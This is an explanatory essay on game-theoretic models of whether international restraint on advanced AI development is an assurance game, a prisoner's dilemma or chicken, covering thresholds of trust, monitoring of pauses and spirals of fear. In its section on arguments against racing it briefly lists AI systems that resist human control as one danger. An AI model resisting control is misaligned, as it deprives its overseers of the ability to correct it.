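# Self-fulfilling expectations in international cooperation on AI

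## When states cooperate only if they expect others to

Some international agreements last only as long as each government expects the others to keep them. A government may be willing to limit its weapons or research if a rival does the same, but not alone, and it usually has to choose before it knows what the rival will do. Governments' beliefs about such an agreement therefore help determine whether it succeeds. If they all expect it to collapse, each has a reason to stop complying, which causes the collapse they expected.

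Limits on the development of advanced AI may be an agreement that states will keep only if they expect others to. Suppose each of two states can restrain (keep to the limits) or race (push ahead). If each wants to restrain provided the other does, experts who publicly doubt that the limits will hold could help make them fail. If each would rather race whatever the other does, the limits would fail anyway, and the experts' doubts would be correct but not a cause of the failure. Scholars dispute which description fits AI because they disagree about what each side stands to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to state their disagreement exactly.

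### Rousseau's hunters and two states

In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), a party of hunters can take a deer only if every hunter stays at his post, but one of them leaves to chase a hare that passes within reach. Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) adds payoffs to the story. A hunter who chases a hare gets 3 whatever the others do, while a hunter who waits for the deer gets 4 if the others wait too and 0 if he waits alone. He should therefore stay if he is confident that the others will stay, and take the hare if he expects them to leave. Game theorists call this the stag hunt, or the assurance game, because each player needs only enough assurance about the others to cooperate.

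Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states deciding whether to arm. The best outcome for each state is that everyone disarms. The second best is to stay armed while the others disarm, the third is an arms race, and the worst is to be disarmed while the others are armed. The same ranking can describe two states deciding whether to restrain or race on AI. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and the other state faces the same ones.

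| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 7 | 4 |

If the other state restrains, a state that restrains gets 10 and one that races gets 7. If the other state races, a state that restrains gets 0 and one that races gets 4. So "both restrain" and "both race" are each an equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither state gains by departing alone. The economist Roger Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if everyone believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting differently, and the forecast would be wrong. That argument is powerful when a game has a single equilibrium, but it gives no reason to predict one of these two over the other.

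### How sure a state has to be

A government rarely knows what its rival will do, so it has to weigh the two columns of the table by how likely each is. Let p be the probability, in this government's judgment, that the other state restrains. Four letters stand for the payoffs:

- R is the payoff when both restrain (10).
- T is the payoff for racing while the other restrains (7).
- P is the payoff when both race (4).
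- S is the payoff for restraining alone (0).

Restraining brings pR + (1−p)S on average, and racing brings pT + (1−p)P. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what a state gains by restraining with a partner that also restrains, weighted by the chance of having such a partner. The right side is what it loses by restraining against a rival that races, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for the point at which the two sides are equal gives the threshold belief, the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which restraint is one's own best choice:

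p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 4/(3 + 4), or 4/7, about 57 per cent. A government that puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60 per cent expects 6 from restraining and 5.8 from racing, so it restrains. At 50 per cent it expects 5 from restraining and 5.5 from racing, so it races. A fall in its estimate from 90 to 60 per cent therefore doesn't change its behaviour, but a further fall to 50 per cent makes it race.

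The formula gives a threshold of 3/4 for Skyrms's hunters and 2/3 for Myerson's stag hunt, which has payoffs of 50, 40, 20 and 0. Myerson also finds a third equilibrium at that threshold, where each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and the other is therefore indifferent between cooperating and not.

Cooperation is harder with more parties. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but that a thousand people can hardly do it, and Skyrms treats this as a stag hunt with many players. Suppose that limits on AI succeed only if five other states all show restraint, and that each does so independently with the same probability. The chance that all five show restraint reaches 4/7 only when that probability is about 89 per cent.

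### The better outcome and the safer one

Both states prefer mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 10, to a mutual race, which gives each 4. Game theorists call mutual restraint the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But a government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats restraint and racing as equally likely, should race, because racing has an average payoff of 5.5 and restraint has 5. The mutual race is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one when a player is unsure about the other. In a symmetric game like this one, two losses determine which equilibrium is risk-dominant. A state that restrains while its rival races loses 4, because it gets 0 instead of 4. A state that races while its rival restrains loses 3, because it gets 7 instead of 10. When the first loss is larger, the probability of rival restraint needed to make restraint worthwhile is above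 one half, so racing is risk-dominant.

Theorists have not settled which of the two equilibria rational players should reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who sought a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game, favoured the payoff-dominant one in 1988. Harsanyi later made risk dominance the criterion instead. Models of how behaviour evolves mostly lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium too. Skyrms describes large populations whose members drift toward whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff and occasionally make mistakes. These populations spend almost all their time hunting hare. He gets a more hopeful result when hunters can quickly learn whom to hunt with, because the stag hunters find each other, but two rival powers cannot choose their partners in this way.

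### Changing one payoff at a time

Jervis lists five changes that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs, namely larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, and larger losses from mutual defection. These lower the threshold that p, a state's estimate of the probability that the other will cooperate, must exceed for cooperation to be worthwhile. The fifth is anything that makes each side more confident that the other will cooperate, which raises p itself.

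Suppose inspections catch violations early, so that a state which restrains alone loses less ground before it can react, and S rises from 0 to 2. The threshold falls to 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. A government that sees only an even chance of its rival restraining now does better to restrain, even though it trusts its rival no more than before. Jervis describes a real proposal with the same logic, a guarantee that white Rhodesians who left the country would get fair payment for their property. Each was willing to stay if most others stayed, but feared being among the last to leave. Because the guarantee meant they would lose less by leaving late, it would have made them more likely to stay.

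The threshold also falls if a mutual race is worse than governments had thought. If P falls from 4 to 2, the threshold is again 0.4. Two kinds of pessimism about AI can therefore have opposite effects. An expert who persuades both governments that a race would be more dangerous lowers the threshold for restraint. If the expert instead persuades each government that the other will cheat, the threshold stays the same and p falls toward it.

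Raising T, the payoff for racing alone, from 7 to 9 raises the threshold to 0.8. At T = 12 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Even a government certain that its rival will hold back gets 12 from racing and 10 from restraint. The threshold is now 2, which is higher than any probability, so no expectation, however optimistic, can sustain restraint in a single play. In this case reassurance is useless and a sceptical forecast does no harm.

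Skyrms shows that a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt if the players may face it again, so a state's best choice can once more depend on what it expects the other to do. With T at 12, suppose that after each round there is an even chance of another, so the game lasts two rounds on average. Each state either always races, or restrains until the other races and then races in every later round. If both follow the second policy, each gets 20. A state that always races against such a partner gets 12 in the first round and an average of 4 afterwards, for a total of 16. If both always race, each gets 8, and a state that starts by restraining against a constant racer gets 4. These are the payoffs of an assurance game with a threshold of one half. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future dealings turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust rather than solving it.

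International relations scholars have used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, treat conflict between states that would both prefer peace as a failure to coordinate on the better equilibrium, and note that another tradition treats it as defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both models are usually inadequate, and that we need better models of how states enforce agreements without a world government. This objection is strong when a two-by-two table leaves out something important, such as a chance to watch the other side and respond. It is weaker when the table is used only to check whether a claim about expectations makes sense on its own assumptions.

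A third game arises if T stays at 12 but a mutual race would be a catastrophe, with P at −4, worse even than restraining alone. In this game, called chicken, each side wants to do the opposite of what it expects from the other. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 90 per cent gets 10.4 on average from racing and 9 from restraining, so it races. At 30 per cent, it gets 0.8 from racing and 3 from restraining, so it restrains. The two choices are equal at 2/3, as the formula gives, with restraint better below that figure and racing better above it. Doubt about the other side's restraint therefore makes a state more careful, the opposite of its effect in the assurance game. In Myerson's example, two people can each claim a valuable object or defer. Whoever expects the other to claim it does best to defer, since a fight is worse than going without.

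### How expectations settle on one outcome

In an assurance game, the payoffs alone do not determine the outcome. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gave the classic account of what else does. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. An absolute majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Schelling called the sample unscientific, and his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station, but the answers were far from random. Grand Central was a focal point, an outcome people converge on because each expects the others to pick it out. It served this purpose because it stood out to everybody, whether or not it was the most convenient place to meet.

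Schelling thought focal points mattered in open negotiation too, because an agreement has to settle at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. His examples included precedents, round numbers and rivers. He also suggested that fact-finding reports influence a bargain less through their facts than by providing a specific suggestion where there was none. By that reasoning, a prominent prediction of failure could become a focal point as easily as a prominent proposal for success, provided that failure is already an equilibrium.

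Each state also has to consider what the other believes. In the example, a government restrains itself only if it sees at least a 4/7 chance that its rival will too, and it knows that the rival is making the same calculation. A government willing to restrain itself may race because it believes that its rival distrusts it. A belief about what others believe is called a second-order belief, and the chain of beliefs about beliefs can continue without end.

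A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which people act differently when a fact is common knowledge than when each person merely knows it. Two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face, which both already know, and says that he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and would have wiped her own face at once. At the second ring both reach for a napkin. The announcement gave neither diner new information about the other's face, but it allowed each to infer from the other's inaction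 that her own face was messy.

### Prophecies that make themselves true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term for a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In his example, an imaginary bank in 1932 is sound until a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. He also applied the idea to nations that believe war between them is inevitable and arm against each other until it comes. He used "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite case, in which a prediction changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true.

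Two different situations can look like self-fulfilling doubt. In the first, two states are holding back, and each thinks it 70 per cent likely that the other will continue to do so. A false report that one state has secretly begun to race lowers the other's estimate to 30 per cent. The second state starts racing, the first responds, and the report becomes true, as the rumour did in Merton's bank example. In the second situation, the two states have been racing for years. Each correctly expects the other to go on, and understands that both would stop if they could count on each other. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, does not count such cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. He compares them to driving on the left in Britain, which every driver does because the others do, without being mistaken about the cause.

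The two processes need different remedies. Good evidence that the report was false can stop the first if it arrives in time. In the second, there is no error to correct, and a state that exercises restraint alone only lowers its payoff from 4 to 0. Myerson argues that people stuck in a bad equilibrium need someone with recognised authority to change everyone's expectations together, and that individuals will abandon the new plan unless it is also an equilibrium.

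Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the original belief be false, which is hard to apply when there is no settled fact beforehand. For example, whether a treaty survives may depend on what its parties come to believe. He asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. It could have in the assurance game, but not in a single prisoner's dilemma, where a forecast that both sides will race is correct but not self-fulfilling. In chicken, if each government believes the other will race, both restrain, which makes the forecast self-defeating.

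The test is hard to apply because nobody observes the outcome that a different belief would have produced. Merton's prophet cites the bank's ruin as proof that he was right all along. Someone who correctly predicts that a treaty will fail can make the same claim, whether or not the prediction helped cause the failure.

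## Whether restraint on AI is an assurance game

Critics of a pause in AI development see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues, like several other researchers, reply that the critics have the payoffs wrong.

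The models in this dispute concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In each model, two players, usually taken to be the United States and China, choose between two policies. The models show which assumptions about danger, advantage and detection lead to which game, but they do not measure what governments want.

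### Two arguments that states would rather both hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous on its advocates' own assumptions. Those advocates assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But a rival that understood this would have reason to attack the project before it was complete. An advantage that large would also require a very rapid leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and such a leap would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the winning state kept control of the system, it would have given a few people overwhelming power over its own society.

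They conclude that each state would rank mutual restraint first. These are their payoffs for one state:

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

The published matrix has "2,0" in the cell where the row player cooperates and the column player defects. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, restraint is better whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma. The numbers fit Katzke and Futerman's description only if the column player's payoff comes first, as the table here assumes.

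On that reading the threshold belief is 1/(8 + 1), or 1/9, so a government would restrain itself if it saw more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival would too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect. But the low threshold depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that valued racing alone at 9 would have a threshold of one half, and one that valued it above 10 would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

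Another example in the same paper describes a state that is much harder to reassure. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. The United States therefore builds, because building carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries 20 per cent. Katzke and Futerman use this example to explain why a state might knowingly risk human extinction. Expectations still matter, because the United States would do better to wait if it were more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. The threshold in the matrix is only 11 per cent. It is higher here because a state that builds first will probably end up as safe as if nobody had built.

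Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the advocates' prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time:

| | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view of the race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
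| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add include AI systems that resist human control, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and preventive war. These make a mutual race worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each side still does best by racing while the other holds back. They then argue that a lead might not bring domination, since rivals could steal the leading model, sabotage it or remain only slightly behind. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still never worse than restraint and is better if the other side races.

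The assurance game appears only in the last row, where the threshold is 1/3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint because they think cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the risk of war. A critic who doubts that rivals can cooperate that well would reject this change and the conclusion that depends on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so 1/3 isn't an estimate of how much trust states need.

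A prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game only if states come to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, so warnings about a mutual race are not enough. The risk of losing control of AI could create that preference, because an uncontrolled system would threaten the state that built it as much as its rival.

### A rising chance of losing control

A model from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, can be used to trace this change numerically. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country develops AGI first and gets A, while the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which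 is less than one half. If either accelerates, each country loses c, the expected harm from loss of control, misuse or war.

By accelerating against a slower rival, a country raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both countries keeping to the baseline and both accelerating are each an equilibrium. The threshold belief is then simply the gain divided by the cost:

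p* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a 25 per cent chance of coming first. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. Suppose also that losing control of AGI would do each country harm worth 200. The expected harm c is then 200 multiplied by the chance that accelerated development leads to a loss of control.

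| Chance of losing control | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | Boundary between the two |
| 20% | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | Assurance game, threshold 1/2 |
| 40% | 60 | 0 | −20 | −40 | Assurance game, threshold 1/4 |

At 5 per cent, a country that is certain its rival will hold back still gets 70 from accelerating and 60 from holding back. At 20 per cent, it gets only 40 from accelerating against a restrained rival, so it holds back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the rival will too. At 40 per cent, a one-in-four chance is enough for it to hold back. If an expert convinced both governments that the true figure was 20 per cent rather than 5, an agreement would become possible, but doubts about whether the other side would comply could then undermine it for the first time.

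A larger prize for the winner has the opposite effect. With a 20 per cent chance of losing control, c is 40. If coming first is worth 200 instead of 100, the gain from accelerating rises to 45 and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If it is worth 60, the gain is 10 and the threshold falls to 1/4. The prize depends partly on how long a lead would last, and experts disagree about that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others' view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

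### When doubt about the other side matters

Roussel and colleagues also allow that the danger may be great enough to make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. In their model, two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the cost of losing control, C, on the same scale.

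Their formulas give three possibilities for equally capable states when the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if it expects the other to race.

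Doubt about the rival can cause a race only in the middle range, and it is most dangerous at the lower end. With these payoffs, the threshold belief is about 79 per cent when C is 2, 48 per cent when it is 3 and 20 per cent when it is 5. If the loser would still get 30 per cent of the prize, the middle range runs from 0.8 to 5.9, so restraint becomes possible even when governments fear loss of control less.

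The model is of limited use for analysing a lasting ban because, even if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, though safely. The payoff for a mutual pause is therefore the value of a careful contest, which a state confident of winning may prefer to a permanent halt.

### Leaders and followers

The middle range shrinks when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice. In the winner-takes-all case, expectations then decide the outcome only if C is between about 2.8 and 4.3. Once the leader's chance exceeds about 79 per cent, expectations don't decide the outcome at any value of C. The leader has little to gain from extra speed and can pause whatever the follower does, while the follower may see racing as its only chance. Roussel and colleagues call the case in which the leader pauses and the follower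 races "subversion". In that case, the leader pauses even if it correctly predicts that the follower will race.

A leader may also refuse to enter an agreement at all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine agreements that rely on tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, which would let states check how others used them. In their model two powers have agreed to limits, and mutual compliance is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first state to defect wins, defection does not pay as long as

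U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for U and 10 per cent for d. With these values, the agreement is stable if w is below 74 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from complying, and so would refuse to join. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, it would expect 0.96 from racing and would join. The follower could also offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader.

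If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, defection is never worthwhile, however likely the defector is to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. For a U of 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33 per cent instead of 67, so on their own assumptions agreements are easier to sustain than Aarne and Petrie say.

### How fast a state detects cheating

The chance that a cheater wins, w, depends on how long it can work in secret. Suppose that two states that defect at the same moment have even odds. Then w stays close to one half if the other side detects cheating at once, and rises if detection takes many months. With U at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, the threshold belief is about 42 per cent when w is 60 per cent and 83 per cent when w is 70 per cent. The agreement passes Aarne and Petrie's test for stability in both cases, but when detection is slower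 and w is 70 per cent, a government that is 80 per cent sure of its rival's compliance would still defect.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma and asks what monitoring would have to achieve. Two countries have paused frontier AI development. If both comply, each gets 2.5, and if both advance, each gets 1.0. If one advances while the other complies, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, assuming that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

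With monitoring, a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme, so the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Gan calculates that a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. Monitoring this reliable turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both countries complying is an equilibrium and so is both racing.

With a 32 per cent chance of detection, however, a cheater would expect a payoff of 2.5, the same as a country that complied, so compliance is worthwhile only for a government that is certain the other side will comply. Gan's payoffs imply that a 40 per cent chance of detection would lower the required probability that the other side will comply to 4/7, or about 57 per cent. At the start of the pause, neither country would pay for more than about a 49 per cent chance of detection, which would lower the threshold to about 36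 per cent. Monitoring that is just good enough to deter cheating when trust is complete is therefore inadequate when experts are publicly questioning whether the other side will comply.

Monitoring also becomes harder as the pause goes on. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. After a year of compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. At Gan's baseline cost, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost delays it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

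Rivals that are closer to equal have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's results suggest that trust is very hard to secure when the leader is barely ahead, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues, trust is irrelevant if the lead is large.

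Monitoring is also useless unless the country that discovers cheating would respond. Gan considers a more dangerous scenario, in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, as in a game of chicken, so detection would not deter cheating. An agreement becomes possible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly and the threat to restart believable. More danger can therefore weaken an agreement in Gan's model, because a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. In the RAND model, more danger only strengthens an agreement, because all the danger arises as soon as one country accelerates and the other cannot reduce it by holding back.

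### Repeated choices and additional states

A government can usually revise its AI policy as it sees what others do. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend the RAND model to many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries receive smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Each country can keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerate in every later round.

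In the first row of the worked example, the chance of losing control is 5 per cent and a single choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the choice is repeated, and in each round without AGI a country gets 5 if both keep to the baseline, 3 if both accelerate and 8 if it alone accelerates. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country expects 105 from continuing to cooperate and 83.5 from defecting, so cooperation can last. If the chance is 50 per cent, it expects 65 from cooperating and 65.5 from defecting, so defecting is slightly better. As in Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, repetition makes the outcome depend on trust, but only while AGI seems far enough away, because a government that expects it very soon has little future cooperation to lose.

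Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by noting that the computing power and talent needed for superintelligence are highly concentrated. They expect more states would leave less room for a moratorium, as an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman implies. If five other states acted independently, even the threshold of 1/9 in *The Manhattan Trap* would require each of them to be about 64 per cent likely to restrain itself.

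### Which game governments think they are playing

These models assume that both governments assess the danger in the same way. If they don't, the less worried government can determine the outcome. Suppose that in the RAND example one country puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent and the other puts it at 20 per cent. The first will accelerate whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will also accelerate, because its payoff is 20 if it accelerates and 0 if it holds back. The only equilibrium is a race, even though the second country would have kept an agreement with a partner that shared its fears. Reassurances between the two countries would not change this, but evidence that persuaded the first country of the danger could.

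There are signs that governments don't yet see the danger as large enough. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so underestimate the risk of losing control of it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that presents Roussel and colleagues' argument to a wider audience, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. Abraham and colleagues likewise expect incentives to favour acceleration until states build ways to reach a common understanding of the risks.

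Roussel and colleagues reply that fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence about the payoffs, since a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think that coming second would be worse.

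States' behavior is also hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A government that believed the first to build it would dominate the world, and that racing was the best policy whatever others did, would probably be racing already. China's apparent restraint might therefore mean that it would hold back as long as the United States did. It might equally mean that its leaders think superintelligence is distant or impossible, in which case they could start racing if they changed their minds, even if they trusted the United States.

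## How a small fear of the other side can spread

A government has to guess its rival's payoffs from behaviour that, like China's apparent restraint, may fit several motives. Even a government that wants only to be safe may race, because it can't rule out that its rival wants more than safety. Some game theorists who have studied how far this fear can spread find that it leaves states with a single equilibrium, so they can't bring about mutual restraint merely by expecting it.

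Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and Jervis gives the classic account of it. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Before the First World War, British leaders objected to Germany's new fleet but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to German trade.

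Doubt can arise even when everyone wants the same thing. In Jervis's version of the stag hunt, a hunter may worry that a companion misunderstands the situation, can't resist a passing rabbit, or distrusts some third hunter. If he voices the worry, the others become more afraid that he will leave and so more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to leave.

Jervis thought that such spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. A government that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious will take a rival's countermeasures as proof of aggression. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. But understanding the dilemma can be risky too. Jervis believed it helped persuade British leaders in the 1930s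 that Hitler had only limited grievances. Later models show that even fully rational governments can fall into the same spiral.

### The conflict game

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, study two states that each decide once, at the same moment, whether to arm or to restrain themselves. In the case of AI, arming corresponds to racing. These are the payoffs for one state:

| | The other state restrains | The other state arms |
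|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 0 | −d |
| **This state arms** | μ − c | −c |

Here μ is the gain from arming against an unarmed rival, d is the larger loss from being unarmed against an armed one, and c is the state's own cost of arming. Both states know μ and d, but each knows only its own c, which can include political and moral costs as well as money. There are three kinds of state:

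- Hawks, with c below μ, arm whatever they expect the other to do.
- Doves, with c above d, never arm.
- Coordination types, with c between μ and d, want to do whatever the other does.

Let q be the probability that the rival arms. Restraint then brings −qd on average and arming brings (1 − q)μ − c, so a state arms if

c < μ + q(d − μ).

Suppose that μ is 1, d is 5, and a state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6. One state in six is then a hawk, one in six is a dove, and the rest are coordination types. A state with a cost of 1.5 would restrain itself if it were sure that its rival would too. But the one-in-six chance that the rival is a hawk is enough to make arming worthwhile for every state with a cost below 1.67. Those states, including the hawks, make up 28 per cent of the total.

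A state that faces a 28 per cent chance of an armed rival should arm if its cost of arming is below 2.11, which raises the chance that a given state arms to 35 per cent. At 35 per cent, arming is worthwhile up to a cost of 2.41, which raises the chance to 40 per cent. Each increase is two-thirds as large as the one before, so the chance approaches 50 per cent.

The end point can also be found directly. Let c̄ be the highest possible cost and x the cutoff below which states arm. The chance that the rival arms is then x/c̄, and a state exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between arming and restraint:

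x = μ + (x/c̄)(d − μ), which gives x = μc̄ / (c̄ − (d − μ)).

With the numbers above, x is 6/(6 − 4), or 3. Half of all states arm, though only a sixth are true hawks. States with costs between 1 and 3 prefer mutual restraint but arm out of fear. Even when neither state is a hawk, both restrain themselves only 36 per cent of the time.

A small increase in d, the loss from being caught unarmed, makes many more states arm. If d is 5.5, the cutoff rises to 4 and two-thirds of all states arm. Once d reaches 6, no doves remain to stop the spread, and every state arms. Baliga and Sjöström show that every state arms whenever d exceeds c̄, however rare the hawks are. For instance, suppose μ is only 0.06, so that 1 per cent of states are hawks, and d is 7. Each new group that decides to arm is then about 16 per cent larger than the one before, and the twentieth includes all the remaining states.

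Small changes in what states believe about each other matter just as much. In the earlier case, where μ is 1 and d is 5, if both governments come to think that costs range only up to 5.5, the share of hawks rises from about 17 to 18 per cent, but the share of states that arm rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the highest cost is 5, a fifth of states are hawks and every state arms.

In the stag hunt with known payoffs, either outcome can follow if both sides expect it, but the conflict game has only one equilibrium, which depends on μ, d and the range of costs. A government can't reasonably be certain that its rival will hold back, because it knows that some governments would arm regardless and that others would arm for fear of facing one of them. Pessimism can still cause an arms race, but only by changing what governments believe about the costs and payoffs.

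### What stops the fear from spreading

The fear spreads only if, at each step, enough states are slightly more peaceful than those already arming. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, express this as a condition on F(c), the share of states whose cost of arming is c or less. Let d be a restrained state's loss when the other side arms. If d exceeds every possible cost of arming, everyone arms when F(c) × d is at least c for every c. An even spread of costs meets this condition. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of states are hawks, all the others have costs close to 3, and d is 7. If only the hawks arm, a restrained state's expected loss is 0.07, far less than the cost of arming, so there is an equilibrium in which the others do not arm.

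Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a game with two types of state, normal ones that want to match the other side and bad ones that always choose conflict. If mistrust, meaning the perceived chance that the rival is bad, is low, both peace and conflict are equilibria, and which one occurs can depend on what each side expects. With the payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0 used earlier for restraint and racing, conflict becomes the only equilibrium when that chance exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

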